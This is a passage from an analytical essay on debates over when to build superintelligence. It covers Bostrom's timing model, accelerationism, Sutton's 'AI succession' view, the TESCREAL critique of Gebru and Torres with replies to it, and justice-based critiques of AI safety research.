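and if the result is negative, the model recommends launching at once. For example, suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, so that *r* is about 0.105. With *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, the best wait is about eight months.

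The table gives more results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Figures in brackets apply a 3% yearly discount to future years of life.

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now (now) | now (now) | now (never) | now (never) |
| 1% | now (now) | now (now) | now (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | now (now) | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
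| 50% | 7 months (8 months) | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

The long waits occur when the starting risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate speed. If safety work achieves almost nothing, waiting reduces the risk very little, and if it progresses very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom says discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high, but in some of these cases 3% is enough. With no safety progress, a 3% discount rate lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%. Doubling the quality of life after AGI makes the launch earlier again.

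The death rate is the input most open to challenge. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant rate, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% a year. Deaths are concentrated in old age, so far fewer people would die during a short wait than in his model. With 0.75% in the formula, the best wait in the 20% example rises from eight months to about 11 years. This correction is rough because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the conclusion that delays should usually be short looks much less secure.

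Bostrom also accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AGI if people could expect a medical breakthrough to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years without AGI. He thinks this scenario is more plausible if AGI is still decades away, but gives no probability for it.

### When to slow down

Critics of acceleration argue that speed raises the risk because hurried developers test less. Bostrom partly agrees. In a more detailed model, safety researchers learn fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when they can study the real system and use it in their work. He therefore favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. His paper doesn't support accelerationists who want no pause at all.

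Bostrom warns that an earlier or badly designed pause could backfire. Work might move to military programmes or less careful countries, and a temporary ban might become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, its end could bring a sudden and more dangerous jump in capability. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, though he notes that any lead is currently only a few months. Under a late pause, companies would also have to stop just when the product they have raced to build is ready to sell.

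Besides objecting to the timing, Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took that gamble. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. Häggström also objects that the model excludes future generations, even though people care about them.

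On the last point, Bostrom says explicitly that the model supports no particular policy on its own and that other important factors affect the best timeline. He also argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. This is a serious consideration, but it gives no one the right to accept the risk on their behalf, and a sick person who chose to gamble on AGI would also be choosing for healthy children.

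Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that some technologies should advance faster than others. Fortune (2023) describes his *My techno-optimism* (2023) as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agrees that delaying technology usually does great harm, but thinks AI is fundamentally different and deserves unusual care. He calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software.

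The idea has attracted some funding. An 80,000 Hours interview with Buterin advertised a start-up programme for defensive technologies that covered 12 weeks of living expenses and gave the organisers an option to invest $250,000 in each company. In a follow-up, Buterin (2025) considered legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

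Defensive technologies are often hard to tell from offensive ones. An AI that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Buterin can reply that his proposal only requires some technologies to favor defense more than others do, and that an air filter is of little use to an attacker. But good filters and secure software would do less against a superintelligence that could find new ways to attack, so his proposal addresses human misuse of AI better than loss of control.

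### Intelligence for its own sake

Early effective accelerationism had much less to do with medicine. The physicist Guillaume Verdon wrote about it under the name Beff Jezos, and the investor Joe Lonsdale describes it as Verdon's response to movements that spread distrust of technology. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more energy. They treat life, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly effective ways of doing this, and conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation capture more energy and grow.

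The case against regulation follows from the same picture. The authors argue that central planners can't understand a system as complex as an economy, while competition tries many things and keeps what works. They cite a theorem from evolutionary biology that a population's average fitness improves faster when fitness varies more. The theorem applies here only by analogy, because it is about inheritance, not about which laws a country should pass.

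Even if the universe favours greater energy use, that doesn't make greater energy use good. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients feed other living things. A better reply for an e/acc supporter is the notes' more practical claim that a civilisation that stops adapting will eventually fail. That is a reason to keep developing technology, but a weak reason to hurry, because a few years' delay makes almost no difference on Bostrom's cosmic timescale.

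The notes declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", which doesn't mean that their authors want people to die. They expect that intelligence must eventually move to other materials to reach the stars, and that conscious machines will outcompete unconscious ones, though they offer no evidence for the second claim. Andreessen lists Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, but in his own manifesto he calls technology "pro-human" and insists that the machines work for people.

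### Machines as successors

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, the training of AI by reward, goes further. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he argued that people should prepare for a transfer of power to AI and not resist it. He laid out a four-step argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: humanity has no single government or shared view of how the world should be run, researchers will figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to AI-enhanced people, is inevitable, and he encourages people to think of the machines as their offspring. The roboticist Hans Moravec used a similar image in his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

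The four steps are a forecast, so someone could accept them all and still be horrified by the outcome. To welcome it, they must also believe that the successors' lives would be worth having, which depends on whether the successors would be conscious and what they would value. The comparison with children only partly supports Sutton's case, because parents expect their children to outlive them but don't usually expect their children to take their homes or cause their deaths.

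A gradual and voluntary succession would avoid part of that objection, since people could choose to enhance themselves or let machines inherit what they no longer needed. People would need enough control over the machines to keep the process voluntary, so even those who welcome successors have reason to care how carefully developers build them.

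## The TESCREAL thesis: a shared ideology with roots in eugenics

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres regard longtermists and accelerationists as one movement, although the two groups disagree about how fast to build AGI. They argue that the movement grew out of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, and that it retains many of the eugenicists' prejudices. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres once wrote alongside leading transhumanists and now identifies as an "ardent apostate", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (May 2026). Their paper, *The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence*, appeared in First Monday in April 2024, about a year after they began using the acronym TESCREAL in public.

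The paper examines which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists the paper's evidence as the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on organisations and their money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. The paper argues that these ideologies descend from eugenics, that eugenicist attitudes survive in them, and that the pursuit of AGI is hurting people now. These claims need different evidence, and any one of them could be true even if the other two were false.

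### Seven ideologies

The table follows Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic guide to the paper.

| Ideology | Central idea | People the paper connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become something more than human | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom, David Pearce, Max More |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and lifespan should grow without limit, helped by free markets | More, Tom Morrow, Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
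| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon bring a break in human history | Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Posthumans and conscious machines should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel, Vitalik Buterin |
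| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Bostrom, Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord, Hilary Greaves, Elon Musk |

Singularitarianism and cosmism are the least familiar of these. An extropian named Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991. Yudkowsky gave the word a stronger meaning in 2000, when he wrote that the singularity is good and that people should help it happen. Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* put the singularity at 2045. Modern cosmism comes mainly from Goertzel, an AI researcher who also popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". In his 2010 manifesto, he looks forward to uploaded minds and "spacetime engineering".

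Bostrom appears in four rows of the table and Yudkowsky in three. Some of the funding overlaps too. Thiel, for instance, gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and was an early investor in DeepMind. This is good evidence that the founders and funders knew each other, but not much evidence about the many people who joined later. The cosmism row has only one name, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has complained that he is said to be in league with cosmists but has never met one.

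Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views and may not know how close they are to people who do. In public they have used the label more freely. In May 2023 the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes Gebru's response that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle". But citing Bostrom on one risk does not commit someone to cosmism, or even to longtermism.

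### The line of descent

The paper divides eugenics into two waves. The first began with the English scientist Francis Galton, who argued in 1869 that talent is inherited and that careful marriages could produce a more gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted people they considered fit to have more children (positive eugenics) and people they considered unfit to have fewer or none (negative eugenics). California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used the state's programme as a model.

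Gebru and Torres date the second wave of eugenics to the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvement within a single generation. Its advocates spoke of individual choice instead of state control, and they say their aims have nothing to do with the first wave. Gebru and Torres doubt this and treat the TESCREAL ideologies as the leading example of second-wave eugenics.

Julian Huxley, a British biologist, is the link between the waves. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, where he wrote that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Nobody seriously disputes this part of the history, and Bostrom's own history of transhumanism also traces the word to Huxley.

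The other six ideologies are harder to connect to eugenics. More and Morrow founded the first organised group of modern transhumanists about thirty years after Huxley's essay, and the later connections are through people who belonged to several groups at once. Effective altruism began with global poverty, so at least one of its sources has nothing to do with improving human stock. Torres's *TESCREAL*, a later entry for the Oxford Research Encyclopedia, adds a second root for the whole movement, nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, whose thinkers hoped to raise the dead and settle space. Cosmism helps to explain the parts of the vision that are furthest from Galton, but it also makes eugenics one of several roots.

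There is strong evidence that transhumanism descends from eugenics. For effective altruism and longtermism, the evidence mostly shows that some of their founders had been transhumanists first.

### What is said to survive

Gebru and Torres trace the movement to build AGI back to eugenics, and they also make the stronger claim that the attitudes of past eugenicists, such as racism, ableism and sexism, remain widespread in it. This claim appears in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces in part.

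They cite messages from 1996 in which leading figures on the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence, while other members worried that the press would call transhumanists "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi". They also cite some rationalists' approval of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on IQ that discussed differences between races. And they point to Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, a founding paper of the field, which includes "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children and gradually lower the intelligence of the species. Bostrom gave this little weight because he thought evolution works so slowly that other developments would make the question moot first, but both the term and the worry came from eugenics.

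In 2023 Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described a score that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested, called PELTIV, for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". People with an average IQ of 100 lost points, and only those with an IQ above 120 could earn them. People working on poverty or climate change got low scores, and people working on AI got the highest. This was a test at one organisation, but it is better evidence than an old quotation because it used a belief about IQ to judge particular people.

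None of this shows how common such attitudes are. Decades of searchable archives from any community will contain ugly statements, and critics quote those. Showing that the attitudes are widespread would require surveying members of these groups and comparing them with similar outsiders, such as other academics or software engineers. Gebru and Torres have shown that some influential people held such views, and that the founders of transhumanism tolerated such views on a mailing list they ran.

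The word "eugenics" also covers very different practices. In the first wave, governments sterilised people against their will on the basis of bad science about which groups were inferior. A couple who choose an embryo without a fatal disease coerce nobody. Someone can still object to that choice, for example because it suggests that some disabled lives are not worth starting, or because social pressure could make it less free than it looks. But the history of forced sterilisation can't settle these objections, because answering them requires looking at how people choose today and what they are told.

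### Bostrom's email

The evidence critics cite most often is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropian list in 1996, when he was a student. He wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites", and added that he liked the sentence and thought it true. He said most people would hear it as an expression of hatred, and used a racial slur to make the point. He said he was concerned that such blunt talk, which he and many others on the list would appreciate, might not work on people outside it.

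Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023, with an apology. He had heard that someone was searching the list's archives, and The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* quotes him as wanting to "get ahead" of the discovery. He called the email disgusting and repudiated it completely. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, reports that he also said he had apologised almost immediately in 1996, and that the email did not represent his views "then or now". His claim about his views in 1996 is hard to reconcile with the email, in which he said he thought the sentence was true.

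In his apology, Bostrom (2023) said it was deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive ability. He did not say whether he thought genes contribute to differences between groups, and wrote that he would leave that question to others with more relevant knowledge.

That passage drew criticism from inside effective altruism. *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, a post on the movement's forum, said the passage sounded like a dog-whistle and that Bostrom came across as someone who might still hold the old view to some degree and was mainly trying to limit the damage. Oxford University investigated and told Bostrom that August that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

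Torres was already writing about longtermism and eugenics when the email came out and was not surprised by it. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres discussed the email alongside Gebru's view that longtermism is "rooted in eugenics". Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* connected the email with criticism of Bostrom's remark about dysgenic pressures.

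The email is direct evidence of what Bostrom was willing to write in 1996. It is weaker evidence about the others on the list, since it gives only his opinion that many of them would appreciate such bluntness. It has no bearing on his arithmetic about future lives, because none of that argument's premises concerns race or IQ and readers can check the multiplication themselves.

### The harms, and the proposed remedy

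The harms Gebru and Torres describe come from what AGI companies do now. They argue that nobody can properly test a system for safety if it is meant to do anything, because it has no defined job to test it against. They also object to the energy and data such systems consume, to describing machines as "thinking", which shifts blame away from the companies that make them, and to the use of the word "safety" by firms whose products are already hurting people.

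The examples include Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, and who said the work left them mentally scarred. Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, lost potential investors who thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the large companies' models performed poorly in those languages. Meta had advertised its Galactica model for scientific work, but in 2022 it withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.

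Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers stop trying to build a system for everything and focus on "well-defined, well-scoped systems". A tool that detects one crop disease or translates one language has a stated purpose, so engineers can test whether it works and users can tell when it fails.

The harms would be just as bad if OpenAI's founders had never heard of transhumanism. Ideology isn't needed to explain low pay for distressing work either, since social media companies have long hired moderators on similar terms. The paper's evidence of harm supports better pay and testing, but it doesn't confirm that the ideology has roots in eugenics. Whether belief in AGI caused these companies to act as they did is a separate question, which depends on their finances, rivalries and motives.

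A narrow purpose doesn't make a system harmless, either. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini found that commercial programs for classifying gender from photographs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But the researchers could measure those errors because the task was well defined, which is a point in favour of the recommendation.

### Paradise, apocalypse and a family quarrel

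Torres also describes TESCREALism as a secular religion. It promises immortality, a heaven built among the stars and an end to suffering, which the transhumanist David Pearce calls "paradise engineering". The singularity resembles the Rapture, an AI catastrophe resembles the Last Judgement, and people who have their bodies frozen have a possible resurrection. Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian and has said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole" after they left. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and author of *Tech Agnostic*, told Religion News Service that this faith is more influential than most of the world's religions.

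Gebru and Torres argue that the promise of utopia serves as the reason to build AGI, and the threat of apocalypse as the reason for trusted people to build it first. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, adopts this reading.

The resemblance to Christianity may help explain why these ideas appeal to people who have lost a faith, but it doesn't show that the ideas are false. Climate scientists also warn of disaster and describe how people could avoid it, and that doesn't make them wrong. Calling these ideas a religion would be more damaging if believers held on to their predictions whatever happened. Yudkowsky, who once expected the singularity in 2025, is a mixed case. In 2000 he wanted to hasten it, and 25 years later he was calling for a global ban on advanced AI. That is an unusually large change of mind, though Torres could reply that Yudkowsky kept the same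 narrative and changed only the outcome he predicts.

In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who feared that AI would cause human extinction. His parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky, one of the "doomers" who expect AI to kill everyone, condemned violence and said that "only law can prevent extinction". The accelerationist Marc Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult" and posted a picture of Charles Manson. Torres, who considers doomers and accelerationists one family, told Religion News Service that family disputes can be vicious but are still among people "who share most everything else".

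In Torres's view, effective altruists and accelerationists differ mainly on timing. Many effective altruists think society is not ready for superintelligence, accelerationists think it is, and both want a civilisation that spreads across the galaxies. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's conclusion that their visions of the future are "more or less identical". Epstein likewise compares the two groups to "sects or denominations". Andreessen seemed to accept the TESCREAL label for a while. Truthdig noted that his Twitter profile once included "TESCREAList", though he may have been joking.

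Yet the shared destination is little help in deciding what governments should do, because Yudkowsky wants to stop the building of superintelligence and Andreessen wants to speed it up. Torres favours a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one, and so is much closer to Yudkowsky on that question than Andreessen is. Torres's encyclopedia entry also says the movement believes humanity must build AGI "as quickly as possible" while keeping it under control, which poorly describes Yudkowsky, one of the movement's central figures by the paper's own account.

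### Replies from inside and outside

The fullest reply is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk by Ozy Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Brennan begins by agreeing with part of the thesis. Andreessen and Yudkowsky both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants can and should spread across the stars. Brennan says an outsider needs to know this to follow their argument, just as a medieval peasant learning about American politics would first need to know what Republicans and Democrats have in common, such as elections and free speech.

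Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as beliefs shared by everyone in it. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about advanced AI but reject transhumanism. Brennan later told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to transform the world roughly as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could either kill everyone or make them immortal. Brennan considers this disagreement important but admits that groups with similar views often dislike each other most.

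Brennan also responds to the thought experiments Torres cites as signs of danger. In one, Bostrom argues that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs the certain deaths of many people. In another, Yudkowsky prefers the torture of one person to specks of dust in the eyes of more people than there are atoms in the universe. Brennan replies that such repugnant cases are common in analytic moral philosophy, the style of ethics that dominates English-speaking universities. Philosophers use them to find where stated principles conflict with intuitions, and mostly don't act on the results. When a theory demands terrible acts for a minute chance of an enormous benefit, longtermist philosophers generally regard this as a paradox to be solved. People who worry about AI usually think the danger is large and near, so they aren't relying on a one-in-a-billion chance.

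Discussing a thought experiment doesn't mean planning to carry it out, but Brennan concedes that these communities are unusual in acting on some of their philosophy. Members talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning refusing to follow an argument past a certain point, and Brennan admits that they can't give a principled account of where to get off. This gives Torres's worry some force. Before he committed his fraud, Bankman-Fried had acted on the movement's advice to earn money in order to give it away. Brennan answers that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement includes some people who do evil. That is a fair defence of the members, but it leaves open whether the movement's habits of reasoning made someone like him more likely to trust his own calculations.

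Brennan also attacks Torres's own programme. Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation, and for an end to economic growth and to attempts to control nature. Brennan asks what would happen to premature babies in intensive care and disabled people who need ventilators. They also point out that a moratorium on AI would need enforcement, perhaps by military force, although Torres criticises Yudkowsky for accepting that a treaty might require it. These are good arguments against Torres's programme if Torres means it literally. They don't rebut the paper, which makes the much milder recommendation to build well-scoped tools, and Brennan spends almost no time on eugenics.

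James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticise the TESCREAL grouping from the left. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, for which Torres once wrote, and Sennesh is a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they argue that the acronym joins philosophies with incompatible doctrines and treats them as a single plot. They disputed the grouping again two years later on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), which also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism".

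Some of the doctrines conflict. Extropians distrusted government and taught that pessimism is self-fulfilling, while Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone unless governments ban it. Effective altruists ask the well-off to give money to the poor, which extropianism never required. A left-wing transhumanist who wants public health care to pay for life extension has very little in common politically with Thiel.

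The label "conspiracy theory" is too strong, because the paper relies on published writings and known donations and doesn't claim that the people involved are acting in secret. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a paper on the disputes between AI ethics and alignment researchers, describes the bundle more neutrally as "distinct but overlapping communities". On that description, a longtermist is more likely to know some transhumanists, but claims about their other beliefs still need evidence.

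Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University who studies machine intelligence, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out many strands of AI's history. He also said few people had engaged seriously with it because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres answered that the framework is relatively new and that scholars are using it more often. Torres also said polemic was "in the eye of the beholder" and that the movement is dangerous, often racist and powerful enough to justify being upset.

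Torres's answer addresses the tone more than the omission. The wish to build a machine with the full range of human abilities is older than any organised transhumanism. In 1955, two years before Huxley's essay and more than three decades before the Extropy Institute, the scientists who launched AI as a field proposed a workshop on machines that could perform "the most advanced human thought activities". The TESCREAL paper covers that proposal as background. The paper's defenders can reply that most researchers stopped talking about such machines after early promises failed, and that transhumanists such as Goertzel revived the subject. That would make the movement important to AGI's revival, but the paper makes the stronger claim that the goal itself belongs to the eugenics tradition.

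### When an origin matters

Galton also developed correlation and regression, partly to study heredity. Researchers now use the same methods to measure racial discrimination in hiring and lending. No one has to reject these methods because a eugenicist developed them. If an idea's origins alone discredited it, AI ethics would lose some of its best tools.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the critics' own method to them. It argues that their talk of secular paradise and apocalypse echoes theological debates of the early and middle twentieth century, which shaped much left-wing thought without people noticing. Even if this is true, Gebru and Torres could still be right about AI companies, just as longtermists could be right even if their ideas have roots in eugenics.

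An idea's origin affects its credibility when people have to take it on trust. Readers can assess the claim that future people matter as much as present ones, and they can check Bostrom's arithmetic, but they can't check Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe in the same way, because it rests on his judgement. If he and the people he consults have spent years in the same few communities, they may share blind spots, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. This applies to any small circle of experts, whether or not it has historical links to eugenics. The remedy is to ask people outside the circle, which the survey of 352 AI researchers cited by Greaves and MacAskill did to some extent.

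An idea's origins can also matter for its effects, if an old assumption still shapes what people do. The most likely such assumption is that intelligence is a single quantity, that some people have more of it, and that the world always needs more. Contributors to the first book on AGI, published in 2007, remarked that general intelligence was an unpopular subject, partly because of the controversy over *The Bell Curve*. But using intelligence research to define AGI doesn't commit anyone to ranking people. The test by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, for example, doesn't measure people's worth.

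To show a harmful inheritance, a critic would have to show that the old assumption shaped a particular decision, such as a rule for hiring staff or choosing training data, and identify who was harmed. PELTIV comes closest because it ranked people by IQ and by cause, but it scored their value to a charity's mission and played no part in the design of an AI system.

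## The justice critique: whose futures are counted

Suppose a society of farmers lived contentedly for a million years but never advanced far beyond simple tools. Under the scheme in Bostrom's 2013 paper, this would be an existential catastrophe of the kind he calls permanent stagnation, because the farmers never reach "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. Plenty of people would happily live in that society, so calling it a catastrophe relies on a particular idea of what humanity is for.

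Critics who write about justice say that a small, well-off and mostly Western group has decided what "humanity" and its "potential" mean, and presents its own preferences as everyone's. This objection doesn't depend on whether longtermism descends from eugenics.

In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview for Mindplex magazine, Torres told Sirius that existential risk at first meant anything that would prevent a posthuman civilisation. This is partly right. One of Bostrom's four categories of existential risk, the "crunch", is a future in which people survive but can never become posthuman. However, his 2002 definition also covers ordinary extinction.

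### Race and the scope of safety

In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro tried to measure whose harms AI safety researchers study. They start from the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued in 2003 that Western thought treated one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as the human being in general. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes a wider criticism of humanism, which holds that Europeans used a supposedly universal idea of the human to justify slavery and colonial rule. Silva and Oduro predicted that a field shaped by this idea of the human would treat threats to "humanity" as catastrophes and injuries to Black people as mere bias.

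The study covered 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model picked out candidates from their titles and abstracts, and a second model coded those in detail. Safety papers, defined as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they overtook ethics papers.

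| | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention any harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Rely on automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |

Only eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them in passing. If safety papers had named Black communities as often as ethics papers did, about 40 would have done so.

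Part of this result comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told the models to put most work on social bias under ethics, and they acknowledge that this partly guarantees a gap. They offer three checks that they say don't depend on the labels, but one, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on them. The check on vocabulary is better because it covers all 254 papers about race in either class. Only three of those papers described racial harm in the language of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers.

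The study also can't show whether safety researchers overlook race more than people who work on translation or image recognition do, because the models didn't code race in the other 63,000 or so papers. Technical abstracts often mention no one, and they are a poor guide to what a field cares about. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, mainly concerned control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, so the same method would suggest that safety researchers hardly write about the catastrophes they supposedly put first. The labels also contain errors. One of the study's authors checked 131 labels on which its models and another model disagreed, and sided with the study's models on 96.

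The paper's evidence about company rules is more direct. AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangers they must act on. Most set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing or hiring. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks do cover discrimination. A company could reasonably use a different procedure for harms that build up gradually than for those that arrive with a new capability. But it would need to have that procedure and give it comparable power to stop a release.

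Safety measures can also cause racial harm. Several papers in the collection found that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. Filters that flag the dialect as abusive silence the people who speak it. These papers were published as ethics research.

### Colonial history and the view from nowhere

In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac examine who bears the burdens of building AI. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, so this criticism came partly from inside an AGI company. The paper uses "coloniality" to mean patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, such as taking labour and data from poor countries and making the decisions in rich ones. One of its examples is beta testing. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried out its methods in Nigerian and Kenyan elections, partly because data protection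 was weaker there, before using them in Britain and the United States.

They argue that engineers who ignore this history will repeat it, though they don't accuse anyone of wanting an empire. They recommend that people in rich countries learn from people in poor ones as well as teach them. The work Kenyans did labelling violent text for OpenAI's filters fits the pattern well. A company that says its product will benefit all of humanity may still impose the early risks on people who have little say in it and may be the last to gain.

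In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (Radical Philosophy, 2021), the philosopher Alice Crary criticises effective altruists' method of judging the world from what the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe". They treat this detachment as a way to avoid bias. Crary argues that some injustices are hard to see from outside, and that people who have lived through them know things a detached observer will miss. In her view, dismissing their knowledge as biased makes the analysis less accurate. She also argues that effective altruists favour small, measurable improvements and leave the institutions that cause suffering in place.

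The second complaint applies to malaria nets much better than to longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for what AI safety spending achieves, and recommend it anyway. Crary's first complaint, though, gets stronger when nobody can check an estimate against results, because the estimate then depends heavily on who is guessing and which possibilities occur to them.

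Effective altruists have a good answer to her on impartiality. Detachment leads a donor in London to care as much about a child in Malawi as about one down the road. Local loyalties and lived experience give most rich people very little reason to send money to Malawi.

### Disability and the idea of a better human

Many longtermists expect humanity to realise its potential partly by improving human bodies and minds, and this requires a view about what counts as an improvement. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents who can choose among embryos should pick the one likely to have the best life. The following year Sharon Duchesneau and Candace McCullough, a deaf couple in the United States, became widely known for seeking a deaf sperm donor in the hope of having a deaf child. They saw deafness as a culture with its own language.

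In *The Minority Body*, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends this outlook. She argues that being disabled is a way of being different and doesn't by itself make a person worse off. Much of the disadvantage comes from how other people treat disabled people and design buildings, schools and jobs. Barnes accepts that disabilities can involve real losses, but so can other features of a life, such as being unable to get pregnant. If she is right, a future with no disabled people would lack something, and planners who assume that everyone would prefer it haven't asked disabled people.

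Bostrom and Ord answered a related worry in 2006 with what they called the reversal test. Under this test, someone who objects to both raising and lowering people's intelligence owes an explanation of why the present level is best. Without one, they may just prefer what they are used to.

The test works well against someone who opposes improving memory without giving a reason. It is much weaker against Barnes, because it assumes a single scale on which more or less of something can be good or bad. A deaf person who values sign language isn't claiming that the present amount of hearing in the world is ideal. Still, her view doesn't rule out treatment for people who want it, including many disabled people. The justice critique is stronger when it opposes one standard for everybody than when it opposes enhancement as such.

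### Indigenous duties to later generations

The Great Law of the Haudenosaunee, the confederacy that Europeans called the Iroquois, requires leaders to consider the coming generations, including people not yet born. Oren Lyons, an Onondaga faithkeeper, has described this as a duty to think of the seventh generation. MacAskill cites both in *What We Owe the Future* as evidence that concern for future people is common sense in many cultures.

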